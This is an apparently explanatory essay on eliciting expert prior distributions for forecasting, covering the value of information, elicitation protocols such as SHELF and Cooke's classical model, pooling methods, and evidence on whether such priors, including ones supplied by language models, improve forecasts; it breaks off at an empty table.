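All Your Bayes' *Quantifying the Expected Value of Information* illustrates the value of information with a car that has a 30 per cent chance of a hidden fault. A repair costs $600 now, and a breakdown would cost $3,000. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $900, so without a test the owner should repair the car. A perfect test would allow the owner to repair only faulty cars, at an expected cost of 0.3 × $600 = $180, so it is worth up to $420. A test that misses 5 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of sound cars is worth $342. The value of perfect information is quick to calculate,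 and if it is less than the cost of interviewing experts, a modeller can rule out the interviews without further analysis.

For the sixth region, suppose that entering earns $100,000 for every point by which growth exceeds a break-even rate, and loses as much for every point below it. Only the expected growth rate matters, currently 6 with a variance of 5.4. A well-calibrated expert with a standard deviation of 2 would move this estimate up or down by a typical amount S, where S² = 5.4²/(5.4 + 4) and S ≈ 1.75. The value of the expert's opinion, in points of growth, is

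S × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], with z = (6 − break-even rate)/S

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If the firm breaks even at 5 per cent growth, the opinion is worth 0.31 points, or about $31,000. If it breaks even at zero, the opinion is worth about $14, because hardly anything the expert might say would keep the firm out. The expert knows equally much in both cases.

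These values assume that the expert is well calibrated, so they are upper limits for an overconfident one. They also rely on simple normal formulas. For larger models, the direct method is to simulate many possible data sets and compute a new posterior for each, but *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation* notes that this is impractical because it requires repeated MCMC. The paper develops a shortcut based on the effective sample size. If a parameter's current distribution has variance V and is worth n₀ observations, then n new observations will move its mean by a typical amount of √(Vn/(n + n₀)).

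### Check that the expert knows something new

Everything so far assumes that the expert's errors are independent of the errors in the data. A sales director who has read the five regional figures will repeat the errors in them. Treating the director's opinion as a prior then counts the same evidence twice, a criticism Lindley also made of empirical Bayes.

To see how much this matters, let a be the standard error of the data's estimate, b that of the expert's, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Giving the expert a weight w and the data 1 − w produces an error variance of

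(1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)ρab

This is smallest when

w = (a² − ρab)/(a² + b² − 2ρab)

The best weight on the expert's prior is zero when the correlation ρ equals a/b, the ratio of the data's standard error to the expert's. In the regional example, the standard errors are 2.3 and 4, so this happens at a correlation of 0.58. At any higher correlation, the best weight is negative.

A correlation of exactly a/b arises when the expert takes the estimate from the data and adds independent errors. Such an opinion adds no information to the data, even if the expert states its uncertainty honestly. If the firm treats it as an independent prior, it will report a variance of 4.0 for its estimate of the average growth rate. The true variance is 6.0, which is higher than the 5.4 from the data alone.

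The forecaster should therefore find out before the interviews what each expert has already seen. Someone who has studied the firm's figures may still be a good source on a quantity those figures don't cover, such as the spread between regions at a competitor. Experts on a panel also overlap in what they know, because people in one industry tend to read the same reports. If the errors of ten equally good experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as that of 1.8 independent experts, and no panel with that correlation, however large, could match more than two.

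Sometimes data on other groups can supply the information missing about one group. Neuenschwander and colleagues analysed a trial of the drug imatinib in 179 patients with ten types of sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue. One type had only two patients, but the pooled model estimated its response rate as precisely as a separate trial of 54 patients would have. A more cautious model, which gave each type an even chance of being unlike the rest, was still as precise as a separate trial of 18. An expert's prior for that type would be worth paying for only if it improved on the pooled estimate.

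### Layers that usually repay elicitation

Expert priors are best suited to quantities that strongly affect the forecast, that cannot be determined from the data, and that experts have learned about elsewhere. Mikkola and colleagues similarly note that elicitation is preferred when a parameter cannot be verified from the data at hand. The average of fifty groups or the seasonal pattern in a ten-year record will rarely meet these conditions.

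An expert's prior can often add a lot to an estimate of the spread between a few groups. Suppose an expert puts this spread, τ, near 3.3 and is two-thirds sure of being right to within a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Near this value, each region supplies so little information about τ that the prior adds as much as about 19 regions would, nearly four times as many as the firm has. Someone who has watched many similar firms expand could plausibly know τ this precisely.

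The curvature of a trend is another good candidate for an expert prior, and not only in forecasts of AI progress. If we fit a quadratic trend to a long series of evenly spaced observations with independent noise and forecast one full record length ahead, uncertainty about the curvature accounts for 97 per cent of the variance that comes from estimating the trend. An expert who knew the curvature exactly would cut that part of the standard error by a factor of more than five. Real experts know it only roughly, but even a rough limit on how fast growth can speed up or slow down may rule out most of the forecast range.

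Events that have never happened are the extreme case. If a region has gone 20 years without losing its main distributor, maximum likelihood puts the annual risk at zero. A uniform prior gives 1/22, or 4.5 per cent. An expert might offer a beta(1, 99) prior, which carries as much weight as 100 years of data and gives 0.8 per cent. Another decade without a loss would lower the uniform prior's estimate only to 3.1 per cent, so the two estimates would still differ by a factor of four. With so little data to correct a mistaken expert, the firm should check whether its decision would be the same at both figures before relying on either.

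## Running an elicitation and turning the answers into a prior

Suppose the firm decides that an expert's view of the between-group spread τ could change its decision about the sixth region. The people who know most about how much the groups differ have probably never heard of τ, so the organisers have to choose questions these experts can answer. They also have to brief and train the experts, fit distributions to their answers, show them what those distributions imply, and combine the results into one prior.

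### Asking about things experts can observe

A sales director can't observe τ but has seen many pairs of regions. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking about quantities that an expert might observe directly. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, call this predictive elicitation. They warn that it takes longer than asking about the parameter itself, because the analyst must work out which parameter values are consistent with the answers.

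For τ, this takes one line of algebra. The true growth rates of two randomly chosen regions differ by an amount with distribution N(0, 2τ²), and half of all draws from a normal distribution fall within 0.674 standard deviations of its mean. Therefore

median gap = 0.674 × √2 × τ = 0.954τ

If the director says that two regions typically differ by 2 points, and "typically" means the median gap between pairs of regions, τ is about 2/0.954 = 2.1. If the director meant the average gap, which is 1.13τ, τ is about 1.8. The question therefore has to specify the median, the gap that half of all pairs exceed.

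The prior also needs a spread around 2.1. A half-normal distribution of scale A has its median at 0.674A, so a scale of about 3 matches the answer. The director supplied only the median and the analyst chose the shape, so the analyst should tell the director that this prior gives a 27 per cent chance that the typical gap is below 1 point and a 4 per cent chance that it is above 6. If the director finds very small gaps less likely than that, a lognormal distribution may fit better. For example, if the director is 95 per cent sure that the typical gap is between 1 and 4 points, log τ has a standard deviation of 0.35.

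The director may be remembering reported figures, which also contain sampling error. With standard errors of 4 points, the median gap between reported figures is 0.954√(τ² + 16), which is at least 3.8 points even if true growth is the same in every region. An answer of 2 must therefore refer to true growth. An answer of 5 would mean τ = 5.2 if it referred to true growth, but only 3.4 if it referred to reported figures. It is safest to ask about firms that count all their sales, because their figures have no sampling error.

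The analyst can check the first answer by asking the director how far apart the best and worst of five regions should be. With τ at 2.1, that gap should be about 4.9 points on average. If the director says 10, the two answers conflict, and the analyst should ask why before fitting anything.

### Choosing and training the experts

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that neither credentials nor peer recommendations predict the quality of judgements about uncertain facts. They advise recruiting people with varied backgrounds. If the experts will meet as a group, they also need to be able to disagree openly. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, advises against inviting someone who will naturally defer to another member, and suggests that an eminent person with immovable views submit those views in writing instead of attending.

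Before the session, the organisers collect the relevant evidence in a dossier and send it to everyone. This counters the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, such as last year's failed launch. When the answers will become a prior, the dossier must leave out the data that the model will later use, here the five regional growth figures, so that they are not counted twice. General guides to elicitation can omit this precaution.

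Training usually includes a practice question, such as what the temperature will be at noon tomorrow. Relying on written instructions alone is risky. When the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) first tried to elicit probabilities remotely, the answers showed that experts had either not read the emailed instructions or not understood them. However, Hanea and colleagues note that nobody has rigorously measured how much training improves experts' judgements.

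### Three protocols

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is designed to produce a distribution that the whole group accepts. O'Hagan describes a one-day workshop in July 2014 that helped the UK government plan for health care in 2035. One quantity the experts estimated was the percentage change in the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over. Five experts each wrote down a plausible range, then a median, then quartiles, which divide the possible values into four equally likely parts. The facilitator then revealed all the answers and asked the experts to explain their differences.

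The facilitator then asked what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Experts can answer this without giving up their own opinions, and O'Hagan has never seen a group fail to agree. To discourage bargaining over the median, the facilitator asked for probabilities at values he had chosen. The group put the chance of an increase above 4 per cent at 20 per cent, although only one expert had given it less than 25 per cent on their own. O'Hagan regrets that the written record omitted the experts' reasons, because readers cannot tell whether the figure is defensible.

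Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity, including some whose true values the analyst already knows. For a well-calibrated expert, the true values should fall into the four resulting intervals 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The calibration score is

C = P(X > 2N Σ sᵢ log(sᵢ/pᵢ))

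where N is the number of test questions, sᵢ the observed share in interval i, pᵢ the expected share, and X has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert's weight is C multiplied by a score for narrow intervals, and is often set to zero if C is below a cut-off.

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. The true values fall in the first expert's four intervals 1, 4, 5 and 0 times, and in the second's 2, 3, 3 and 2 times. Their calibration scores are 0.68 and 0.10, so the second expert's intervals would have to be nearly seven times as informative to get the same weight. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2019), the model has been applied to nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

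IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts answer privately, discuss an anonymous chart of everyone's answers, and then answer privately again. The analyst combines the second answers with a formula. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) recommends IDEA for trials in rare diseases, where experts live far apart and test questions with known answers are scarce.

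| | SHELF | Classical model | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each expert gives | Plausible range, median, quartiles | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | Lowest, highest and best value, and confidence in the range |
| Discussion | After private answers | None | Between two rounds of private answers |
| Combination | Distribution agreed by the group | Average weighted by test results | Average, usually with equal weights |
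| Recommended number of experts | 4 to 8 | At least 5 | 10 to 20 |

O'Hagan objects to the classical model's reliance on extreme percentiles. He asked people on his courses for an upper limit on the length of a taxi journey, and their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked them to be 95 per cent sure or "almost sure". This was a single small experiment, but it supports using quartiles instead. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to show which protocol works best, so the choice depends largely on practical matters. SHELF would suit the firm if its experts can meet, and IDEA if they cannot. The classical model would need test questions close to the real one, such as growth in regions that similar firms have already entered. The next section covers how well the classical model's weights perform.

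### Fitting and pooling the answers

Suppose an expert puts the quartiles of average growth μ at 4 and 8 per cent. For a normal distribution, the quartiles are 0.674 standard deviations from the mean, so the fit is N(6, 3²). The fit also depends on the expert's answer to IDEA's confidence question. A range from 2 to 10 held with 70 per cent confidence implies a standard deviation of 3.9. If the analyst wrongly treats it as a 95 per cent range, the standard deviation falls to 2.0.

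If one expert gives N(4, 2²) and another gives N(10, 2²), averaging their percentiles gives N(7, 2²), with a 95 per cent interval from 3.1 to 10.9. Averaging their probability densities, known as linear pooling, gives an interval from 0.7 to 13.3. Linear pooling treats each expert as equally likely to be right, so disagreement widens the prior, whereas percentile averaging yields a prior no wider than either expert's own, however far apart the two are. Jiang and colleagues call the evidence on percentile averaging mixed and say linear pooling may perform better. Linear pooling is the safer choice for a prior that few data can correct.

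A model with several hyperparameters needs a joint prior. SHELF can elicit dependence by asking for the probability c that two quantities will both be above their medians or both below. If their joint distribution is normal, the correlation is

ρ = sin(π(c − ½))

so an answer of 70 per cent implies a correlation of 0.59. With three or more quantities, such answers can contradict one another, and O'Hagan considers methods of this kind unreliable beyond four or five. It is often easier to redefine the quantities so that they are independent. The health workshop split the number of illnesses in 2035 into the rate in 2012, the change in that rate and the future population, and only the change required experts.

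### What more experts can add

The *bias-information-noise model* helps explain how many experts are enough. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with forecasters who predict whether two coin tosses will both be heads. Without any information about the tosses, the right forecast is 25 per cent. Someone who learns the result of the first toss will forecast either 0 or 50 per cent, and this variation reflects information. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also forecast either 0 or 50 per cent, but this variation is noise. Someone who believes the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time will forecast 36 per cent, which is bias.

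In the full model, an event happens if a hidden normal variable Z* is positive, and each forecaster forms an impression Z of it. Bias, information and noise are then

bias = E[Z] − E[Z*]

information = Cov(Z, Z*)

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, applied the model to a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained forecasters a month before the outcome, less noise improved the Brier score by 0.07, while added bias and lost information worsened it by 0.02. The bias arose because averaging probabilities pulls the result towards 50 per cent. Averaging on the scale of Z avoids most of this pull. Forecasts of 99 and 60 per cent then combine to 90 per cent instead of 80.

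Increasing the crowd from 5 to 75 forecasters brought only a small further gain. If the noise in each forecast is independent, averaging n forecasts divides its variance by n, so averaging five removes 80 per cent of the variance and averaging ten removes 90 per cent. Averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares. The tournaments covered yes-or-no events rather than spreads between regions, but the same arithmetic applies to averages of numerical estimates. Hanea and colleagues conclude that 5 to 12 experts are enough for a fairly stable average, and that people beyond the twelfth add very little. IDEA's higher recommendation allows for dropouts and for several small sessions, but a firm with six good candidates does not need to search for ten more.

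Averaging also discards useful information when forecasters disagree because they know different things. Satopää and colleagues therefore suggest giving everyone the same information before averaging. This supports holding a discussion round, as long as the experts write down their own answers first.

### Hours, people and money

The health workshop took a full day and produced three distributions. Training, a practice elicitation and a review of the evidence filled the morning, and work on the illness rate for people aged 85 and over began at 14:15. If the day lasted eight hours, the five experts spent 40 hours in total, or about 13 hours per distribution. Simpler questions take less time, and Hanea and colleagues cite advice that 20 IDEA questions in a day is reasonable.

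Remote sessions have to be shorter, and a guide from the University of York limits them to two hours. That should be enough for one or two quantities, since Jiang and colleagues found that 15 minutes of discussion generally covered two. They estimate that preparation takes much longer, from two weeks to four months, and that the elicitation itself takes another two to six weeks.

Recruitment can also be slow. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, the researchers emailed 27 cancer and urology specialists. Ten agreed to take part, and the researchers interviewed seven. Working remotely saves travel, but Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *EXPLICIT*, note that it lowers response rates and leaves experts with less help. According to *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, individual interviews take more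 of the organisers' time than group sessions but cost less.

Published budgets for elicitations are much harder to find than published timetables, so a forecaster usually has to estimate the cost from the hours involved. Suppose six experts each spend three hours on reading and a remote session, an analyst and a facilitator each work full-time for two weeks, and everyone costs $100 an hour. The experts cost $1,800 and the organisers $16,000, for a total of $17,800. At the same rate, the $3,000 elicitation in the previous section would buy only 30 hours, enough for one analyst to interview two or three people. The full exercise would be worth its price for the firm that breaks even at 5 per cent growth, because the expert's opinion was worth $31,000 to that firm.

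Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the needed science. O'Hagan agrees that elicitation is not cheap, but argues that experimental data with the same information would almost always cost more. Sometimes researchers cannot collect enough data, whatever their budget. One trial in a rare childhood disease of the blood vessels would have needed 513 patients by the usual sample-size calculation, but its organisers expected to recruit 40.

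### How a bad elicitation shows

Anchoring occurs when a number in the question pulls the answer towards it. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 course participants for the probability that more than 8 million Muslims lived in England and Wales, and the probability that more than 2 million did. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher average probabilities for both. Asking half the experts the questions in reverse order can reveal anchoring, but with a small panel only a large effect will be detectable. SHELF reduces anchoring by letting each expert supply the first numbers.

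Offering categories can distort answers in a similar way. When O'Hagan asked how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics, participants gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7 per cent. When he split that category in two, the parts added up to 10.4 per cent. The sample was small, but the result is a reason to ask for quartiles instead of probabilities for a list of ranges.

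Overconfidence is easiest to see on questions with known answers. In some studies, as few as 65 per cent of true values fell inside experts' 95 per cent intervals. If the errors are normal, their standard deviation was about 2.1 times what the experts stated, so doubling the stated value would almost correct even this. Without test questions, intervals that hardly overlap across a panel are a warning sign, because most of them must be wrong. In SHELF, the facilitator also asks experts to imagine that the true value is just outside their range. Anyone who can easily explain such a result should widen the range.

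Experts who have already seen the data tend to give medians close to its estimate and to cite its figures when they explain their answers. A median can also be close because the expert is right, so the written reasons are better evidence that the expert relied on the data than the median is. Widening the prior would not stop the data from counting twice, once in the prior and once in the likelihood.

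A joint prior can imply absurd forecasts even when each part looks sensible. Suppose a sales index stands at 100. An expert expects it to rise by 5 points a year, with a standard deviation of 2, and thinks this annual rise could itself change by about 1 point a year in either direction. If the two are independent, sales in ten years have a mean of 150 and a variance of

(10 × 2)² + (½ × 10² × 1)² = 2,900

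This gives a 95 per cent range from 44 to 256, which the expert may find ridiculous. Almost all of the width comes from the curvature, which hardly anyone can judge directly, so asking about sales in ten years is better. If the expert's 95 per cent range is 90 to 210, the standard deviation of the annual change must fall from 1 to 0.46. Simulating forecasts from the prior before fitting, as in the prior predictive checks described earlier, reveals such problems while the experts are still available.

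### Protection against a wrong prior

Doubling the stated standard deviation weakens a prior whether or not it is right. A *robust mixture prior* instead weakens it mainly when the data disagree:

p(μ) = (1 − w) × expert's prior + w × vague prior

Here w is the probability, set in advance, that the expert's prior is unreliable. The data then update it:

new w = w × m₀/[w × m₀ + (1 − w) × m₁]

where m₀ and m₁ are the probability densities of the data under the vague prior and the expert's prior.

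Suppose an expert says that average growth is 15 per cent with a standard deviation of 2, and the firm sets w at 20 per cent. The vague prior has the same centre and a standard deviation of 10. The regional figures average 6 per cent, and this average has a variance of 5.4 if τ is fixed at 3.3. These figures raise w from 20 to 79 per cent. The estimate of average growth becomes 7.4 per cent, compared with 11.2 under the expert's prior alone. If the expert had said 7 per cent and the vague prior had been centred there too, w would have fallen to 7 per cent, leaving 93 per cent of the weight on the expert's prior. Jiang and colleagues recommend deciding before a trial how to handle a conflict between the prior and the data, since people who have seen the result can choose the weight that suits them.

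A mixture gives much less protection for τ, because five regions provide so little information about it. In a mixture of half-normal priors with scales 3 and 10, again starting with w at 20 per cent, the data move w only to 16 per cent. The forecast then gives negative growth in the sixth region a probability of about 7 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under the tighter prior alone and 14 per cent under the broader one. Starting from even weights gives about 9 per cent. The firm's limit was 10 per cent, so it would enter the region under either mixture, though even weights bring the probability close to that limit.

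## Whether elicited priors have improved forecasts

Most evidence on elicitation concerns the accuracy of the experts' own answers, which researchers can check against facts the experts did not know. Testing whether a prior improved a forecast requires two forecasts from the same model, one with the prior and one without it, and an outcome to score them against. Economists have made such comparisons with survey forecasts, and statisticians have recently made them with priors from language models. Such comparisons are very rare for priors elicited from expert panels.

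### How well calibrated experts are

The largest record of experts' accuracy comes from Cooke's classical model, because every study that uses it includes test questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, on subjects ranging from volcanoes to child health insurance. Of the 320 experts, 233 had a calibration score of 0.05 or lower, whereas only about 16 would have scored that low by chance if all had been well calibrated. About a third scored below 0.0001. For comparison, a well-calibrated expert has a 7 per cent chance of seeing three or more of ten true values fall outside their 90 per cent intervals, and a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing five or more.

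Newer studies have produced similar results. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extends the record to 49 studies, in which 133 of 516 experts passed the same threshold. Most panels contain at least one well-calibrated expert, but about a fifth of those in the first 33 studies had none. Experts also did worse in a large World Health Organization project that questioned them remotely. Colson and Cooke suspect the remote format was the cause but cannot confirm it.

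In one of the 33 studies, nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species carried by ships had done to the Great Lakes. They also answered 13 test questions, on subjects such as fish catches and spending on sport fishing, for which US agencies later published the figures. The experts' calibration scores ranged from less than 0.00000001 to 0.45, and the classical model gave all the weight to two of them. The weighted combination scored 0.93 for calibration, against 0.04 for an equal-weight average of all nine, whose intervals were on average 34 per cent wider. The two methods gave similar median estimates of the damage. However, the same 13 questions were used both to set the weights and to test the result, which favours the weighted combination.

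### Do performance weights work on new questions?

This problem affects any test on the questions that set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that performance weights beat equal weights on such questions in all but one of the 33 studies. To test whether the advantage would hold on other questions, Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and predicted the missing answer. Cooke (2008) instead took 13 panels with many test questions and predicted each half of the questions from the other half. Later reviews held back a fifth of the questions and averaged the results over every way of choosing that fifth, most recently Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and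 weighting*.

| Test | Questions held back | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Colson and Cooke | A fifth | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | A fifth | 42 of 49 studies |

Clemen's result was not statistically significant. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng twice extended the test, which removes one question at a time, and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies but not across 40. The favourable results come largely from Cooke and his collaborators, who reply that Lin and Cheng's figures differ from those of the standard software and that the test is biased against performance weights.

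They illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert gives it an 80 per cent chance of landing heads and another gives it 20 per cent. In ten tosses it lands heads five times, so both experts fit the record equally well and their weighted average is 50 per cent. Now remove one tail. The first expert fits the other nine tosses four times as well and gets four times the weight, so the combined forecast gives the removed tail a probability of only

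0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent

The same happens with every toss, and over all ten the likelihood falls to about 1 per cent of what equal weights would achieve.

The objection is correct but explains only part of the loss. If the coin is fair, the next toss is equally likely to be heads or tails whatever came before, so the weighted forecast assigns the actual outcome a probability of 68 per cent half the time and 32 per cent the other half. Over ten tosses, this would typically reduce the likelihood by a factor of two, compared with a factor of nearly 90 in the biased test. Weights based on few questions therefore do some harm when the experts are equally good.

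The choice of score also affects which weights do better. The tests in the last two rows of the table multiply the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the intervals are, and the classical model maximises this same product when it sets the weights. On calibration alone, equal weights did better in the 49 studies, with an average score of 0.54 on held-out questions compared with 0.43 for performance weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weights did better overall because their intervals were narrower. Narrower intervals are worth some loss of calibration when plenty of data will follow, but calibration matters more for a prior that few data can correct, such as one on the spread between five regions.

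Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are real. For each study, they shuffled the answers to every question among the panel members 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels' scores. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. They conclude that experts differ persistently, and that equal weights therefore cannot be as good as performance weights.

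The first conclusion is well supported, but the second does not follow from it. Experts can differ in skill even when a dozen test questions are too few to measure the differences. In a study of future sea levels with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

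Clemen also asked whether the method rewards experts for answering each question honestly. Cooke (2016) replies in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that honesty maximises an expert's expected score in the long run, over many questions. This leaves open whether an expert could gain by answering a single question dishonestly.

### Pooling may matter more than weighting

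Asking experts for full distributions can help even a forecaster who needs only a central estimate. In an elicitation at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because very high answers pull an average up further than very low ones can pull it down. The median of their pooled distribution was close to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted by performance.

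Across 570 test questions, the average of the experts' medians was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of the equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times as far as the median of the performance-weighted pool. These ratios imply that performance weighting reduced the error by about 12 per cent compared with equal weighting. The 2019 draft of the same analysis implies 18 per cent. Both figures probably overstate the benefit of weighting, because they appear to use the same questions to set the weights and to test them. The comparison between the equally weighted pool and the average of medians does not have this problem, because neither uses test results.

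A test on held-out questions from the older studies supports performance weighting. Colson and Cooke report that Justin Eggstaff and colleagues found the performance-weighted median closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74 per cent of 75 million predictions. This is weaker evidence than the number of predictions suggests, because they reuse the answers from 62 studies many times.

All these tests use questions whose answers the organisers knew or would soon learn. Researchers later observed the quantities that the experts had been hired to estimate in only two of the 45 studies before 2006, and in none of the next 33. The reviewers also did not test whether combining the experts' distributions with a model and data improved the forecast. The reviews' results support checking experts' calibration, but they cannot show how much an elicited prior will improve a forecast.

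### Survey expectations in economic models

Economists can measure that gain more easily, because professional forecasters have answered regular surveys for decades and outcomes become known every quarter. In 2013, Jonathan Wright proposed a "democratic prior" for a vector autoregression, a model that forecasts several series from their recent values. The prior centres the long-run mean of each series on survey respondents' long-range forecasts.

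A model with one series shows where this should help. If the series has long-run mean μ and a fraction a of any deviation from it survives each quarter, the forecast h quarters ahead is

μ + aʰ × (latest value − μ)

In a forecast h quarters ahead, the weight on the long-run mean μ is 1 − aʰ. With a = 0.8, it is 20 per cent one quarter ahead, 59 per cent after a year and 83 per cent after two years. Suppose that the long-run mean of inflation has fallen from 4 to 2 per cent, but the model still estimates it at 4 because most of its data come from the earlier period. This error adds 0.4 points to next quarter's forecast and 1.7 points to the forecast two years ahead.

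Wright tested the prior on US data as they stood at each forecast date. Pulling the model strongly towards the survey expectations gave good forecasts for a range of economic variables. He attributed this to how quickly respondents notice shifts in long-run levels. By the formula above, the gain should be largest at long horizons and for series whose mean has moved, such as inflation and interest rates. The survey can add little where the mean has been stable, because the data already determine it.

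Survey respondents have seen the same data as the model, so a prior based on their answers partly counts the data twice. Any resulting error would show up in the real-time test scores.

In a 2021 European Central Bank study, Marta Bańbura and colleagues tested whether adding survey forecasts to such models improves their medium-term forecasts of euro-area inflation and GDP growth. They used the bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects probabilities as well as central forecasts. They adjusted the models' forecasts by *tilting*, which changes a distribution as little as possible while making it match a chosen feature of the survey. For example, tilting a normal forecast N(m, s²) to a survey mean of m′ gives N(m′, s²), so the centre moves and the width stays the same.

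Tilting the forecasts to match the survey means improved both point forecasts and calibration, but matching the survey's variances as well made the results worse. The respondents' central forecasts were good, but their probability distributions performed poorly for every variable and horizon.

Under the log score, a bad variance can undo the benefit of a good mean. A normal forecast whose mean is off by half a standard deviation scores 0.125 nats worse on average than the correct forecast, while one with the right mean but half the correct standard deviation scores 0.81 nats worse. A forecaster who uses a survey to set a prior should therefore take the mean from the survey and estimate the standard deviation from past forecast errors.

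### Adjustments to sales forecasts

In many firms, planners adjust the model's sales forecasts, ostensibly to allow for events the model leaves out, such as promotions. These adjustments are not formal priors, but they allow a direct test of whether judgement improves forecasts, because firms record the forecast before and after each change and later observe the sales.

For a 2009 study, Robert Fildes and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. On average, planners' adjustments to the forecasts improved accuracy at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners are generally too optimistic about sales.

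Some algebra helps to interpret the result for small adjustments. If sales exceed the computer's forecast by e and the planner raises the forecast by A, the squared error changes by

(e − A)² − e² = A(A − 2e)

An adjustment in the right direction helps whenever it is smaller than twice the original error, so a small adjustment can do harm only if its direction is wrong or the original forecast was already very close. Planners who make many small adjustments are probably reacting to noise. A large adjustment usually needs a specific reason, such as a planned promotion, and the model often lacks that information.

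Large upward adjustments can still overshoot. Suppose the computer forecasts sales of 100, a planner raises this to 140, and the firm sells 115. The adjustment was in the right direction but increased the error from 15 to 25. Half the adjustment would have cut the error to 5. Fildes and colleagues fitted statistical corrections for such biases. A firm can do the same by regressing the computer's past forecast errors on past adjustments. If the slope is 0.5, the firm should apply half of each new adjustment. Upward and downward adjustments need separate slopes because their biases differ.

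Sales planners make thousands of judgements about similar quantities, so a firm can learn from their record how far to trust them. An expert panel that meets once leaves no such record, so the firm usually has to guess how far to discount the panel's prior on the spread between its regions.

### Clinical trials and health economics

The case for elicited priors is strongest in rare-disease trials, which cannot recruit enough patients to do without them, but the small number of patients also makes these trials poor tests of the priors. MYPAN, the trial mentioned earlier in a rare childhood disease of the blood vessels, had a target of 40 patients and recruited 11. Four of the six children on the new drug and four of the five on the standard one went into remission within six months. When these results were combined with the experts' prior, the estimated remission rates were about 71 and 75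 per cent respectively.

The prior made the analysis possible, but the trial provides little evidence of whether the experts' estimates are right. Even if the new drug's true remission rate were only 50 per cent, four or more of six patients would go into remission 34 per cent of the time.

Larger trials can better test clinicians' expectations. In the 1990s, the organisers of two British trials asked clinicians how much an intensive radiotherapy schedule called CHART would improve survival. The clinicians expected a benefit in both lung cancer and head and neck cancer. Two-year survival rose from 20 to 29 per cent in the lung trial, but there was no clear difference in the head and neck trial. Two trials are too few for a general conclusion, but reviews of publicly funded trials by Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues found that new treatments turn out better than established ones only slightly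 more than half the time, so a clinician who routinely expects a substantial benefit will often be wrong.

The evidence on elicited priors is weakest for small trials, where the priors matter most. A trial with thousands of patients can show whether the experts were right, but its result would have been nearly the same without their priors. In a trial with 11 patients, the prior has a large effect on the result, but there are too few patients to check it.

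To decide whether a drug is worth its price, health economists often need values that no trial has measured, such as survival many years after treatment. An elicited distribution makes the uncertainty in the decision explicit, which is useful even if the forecast is no more accurate. But the health service observes only the consequences of the choice it made, so it rarely learns whether a different prior would have led to a better choice. Long-term survival is an exception, because later follow-up of the same patients can show how long they lived. Health economists could use such follow-up far more often than they do to check whether the experts' forecast beat a simple extrapolation of the trial data.

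### Priors from language models

A language model can supply a prior for the cost of a few queries, so even a small improvement in forecasts would justify the expense. Zou and Liu (2026) tested such priors in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, using regression models with few observations. A regression coefficient measures how much the outcome changes with one input while the others stay fixed. Zou and Liu described each data set to a language model and asked it for a mean and standard deviation for every coefficient. They fitted the regression with this prior and with ordinary priors centred on zero, and compared the errors on held-out data over 100 random splits.

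The table compares the language model's prior with the best of three ordinary priors. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, produced the New York prior, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced the other elicited priors.

| Typical error on held-out data | 20 observations: ordinary prior | 20 observations: language model | 50 observations: ordinary prior | 50 observations: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
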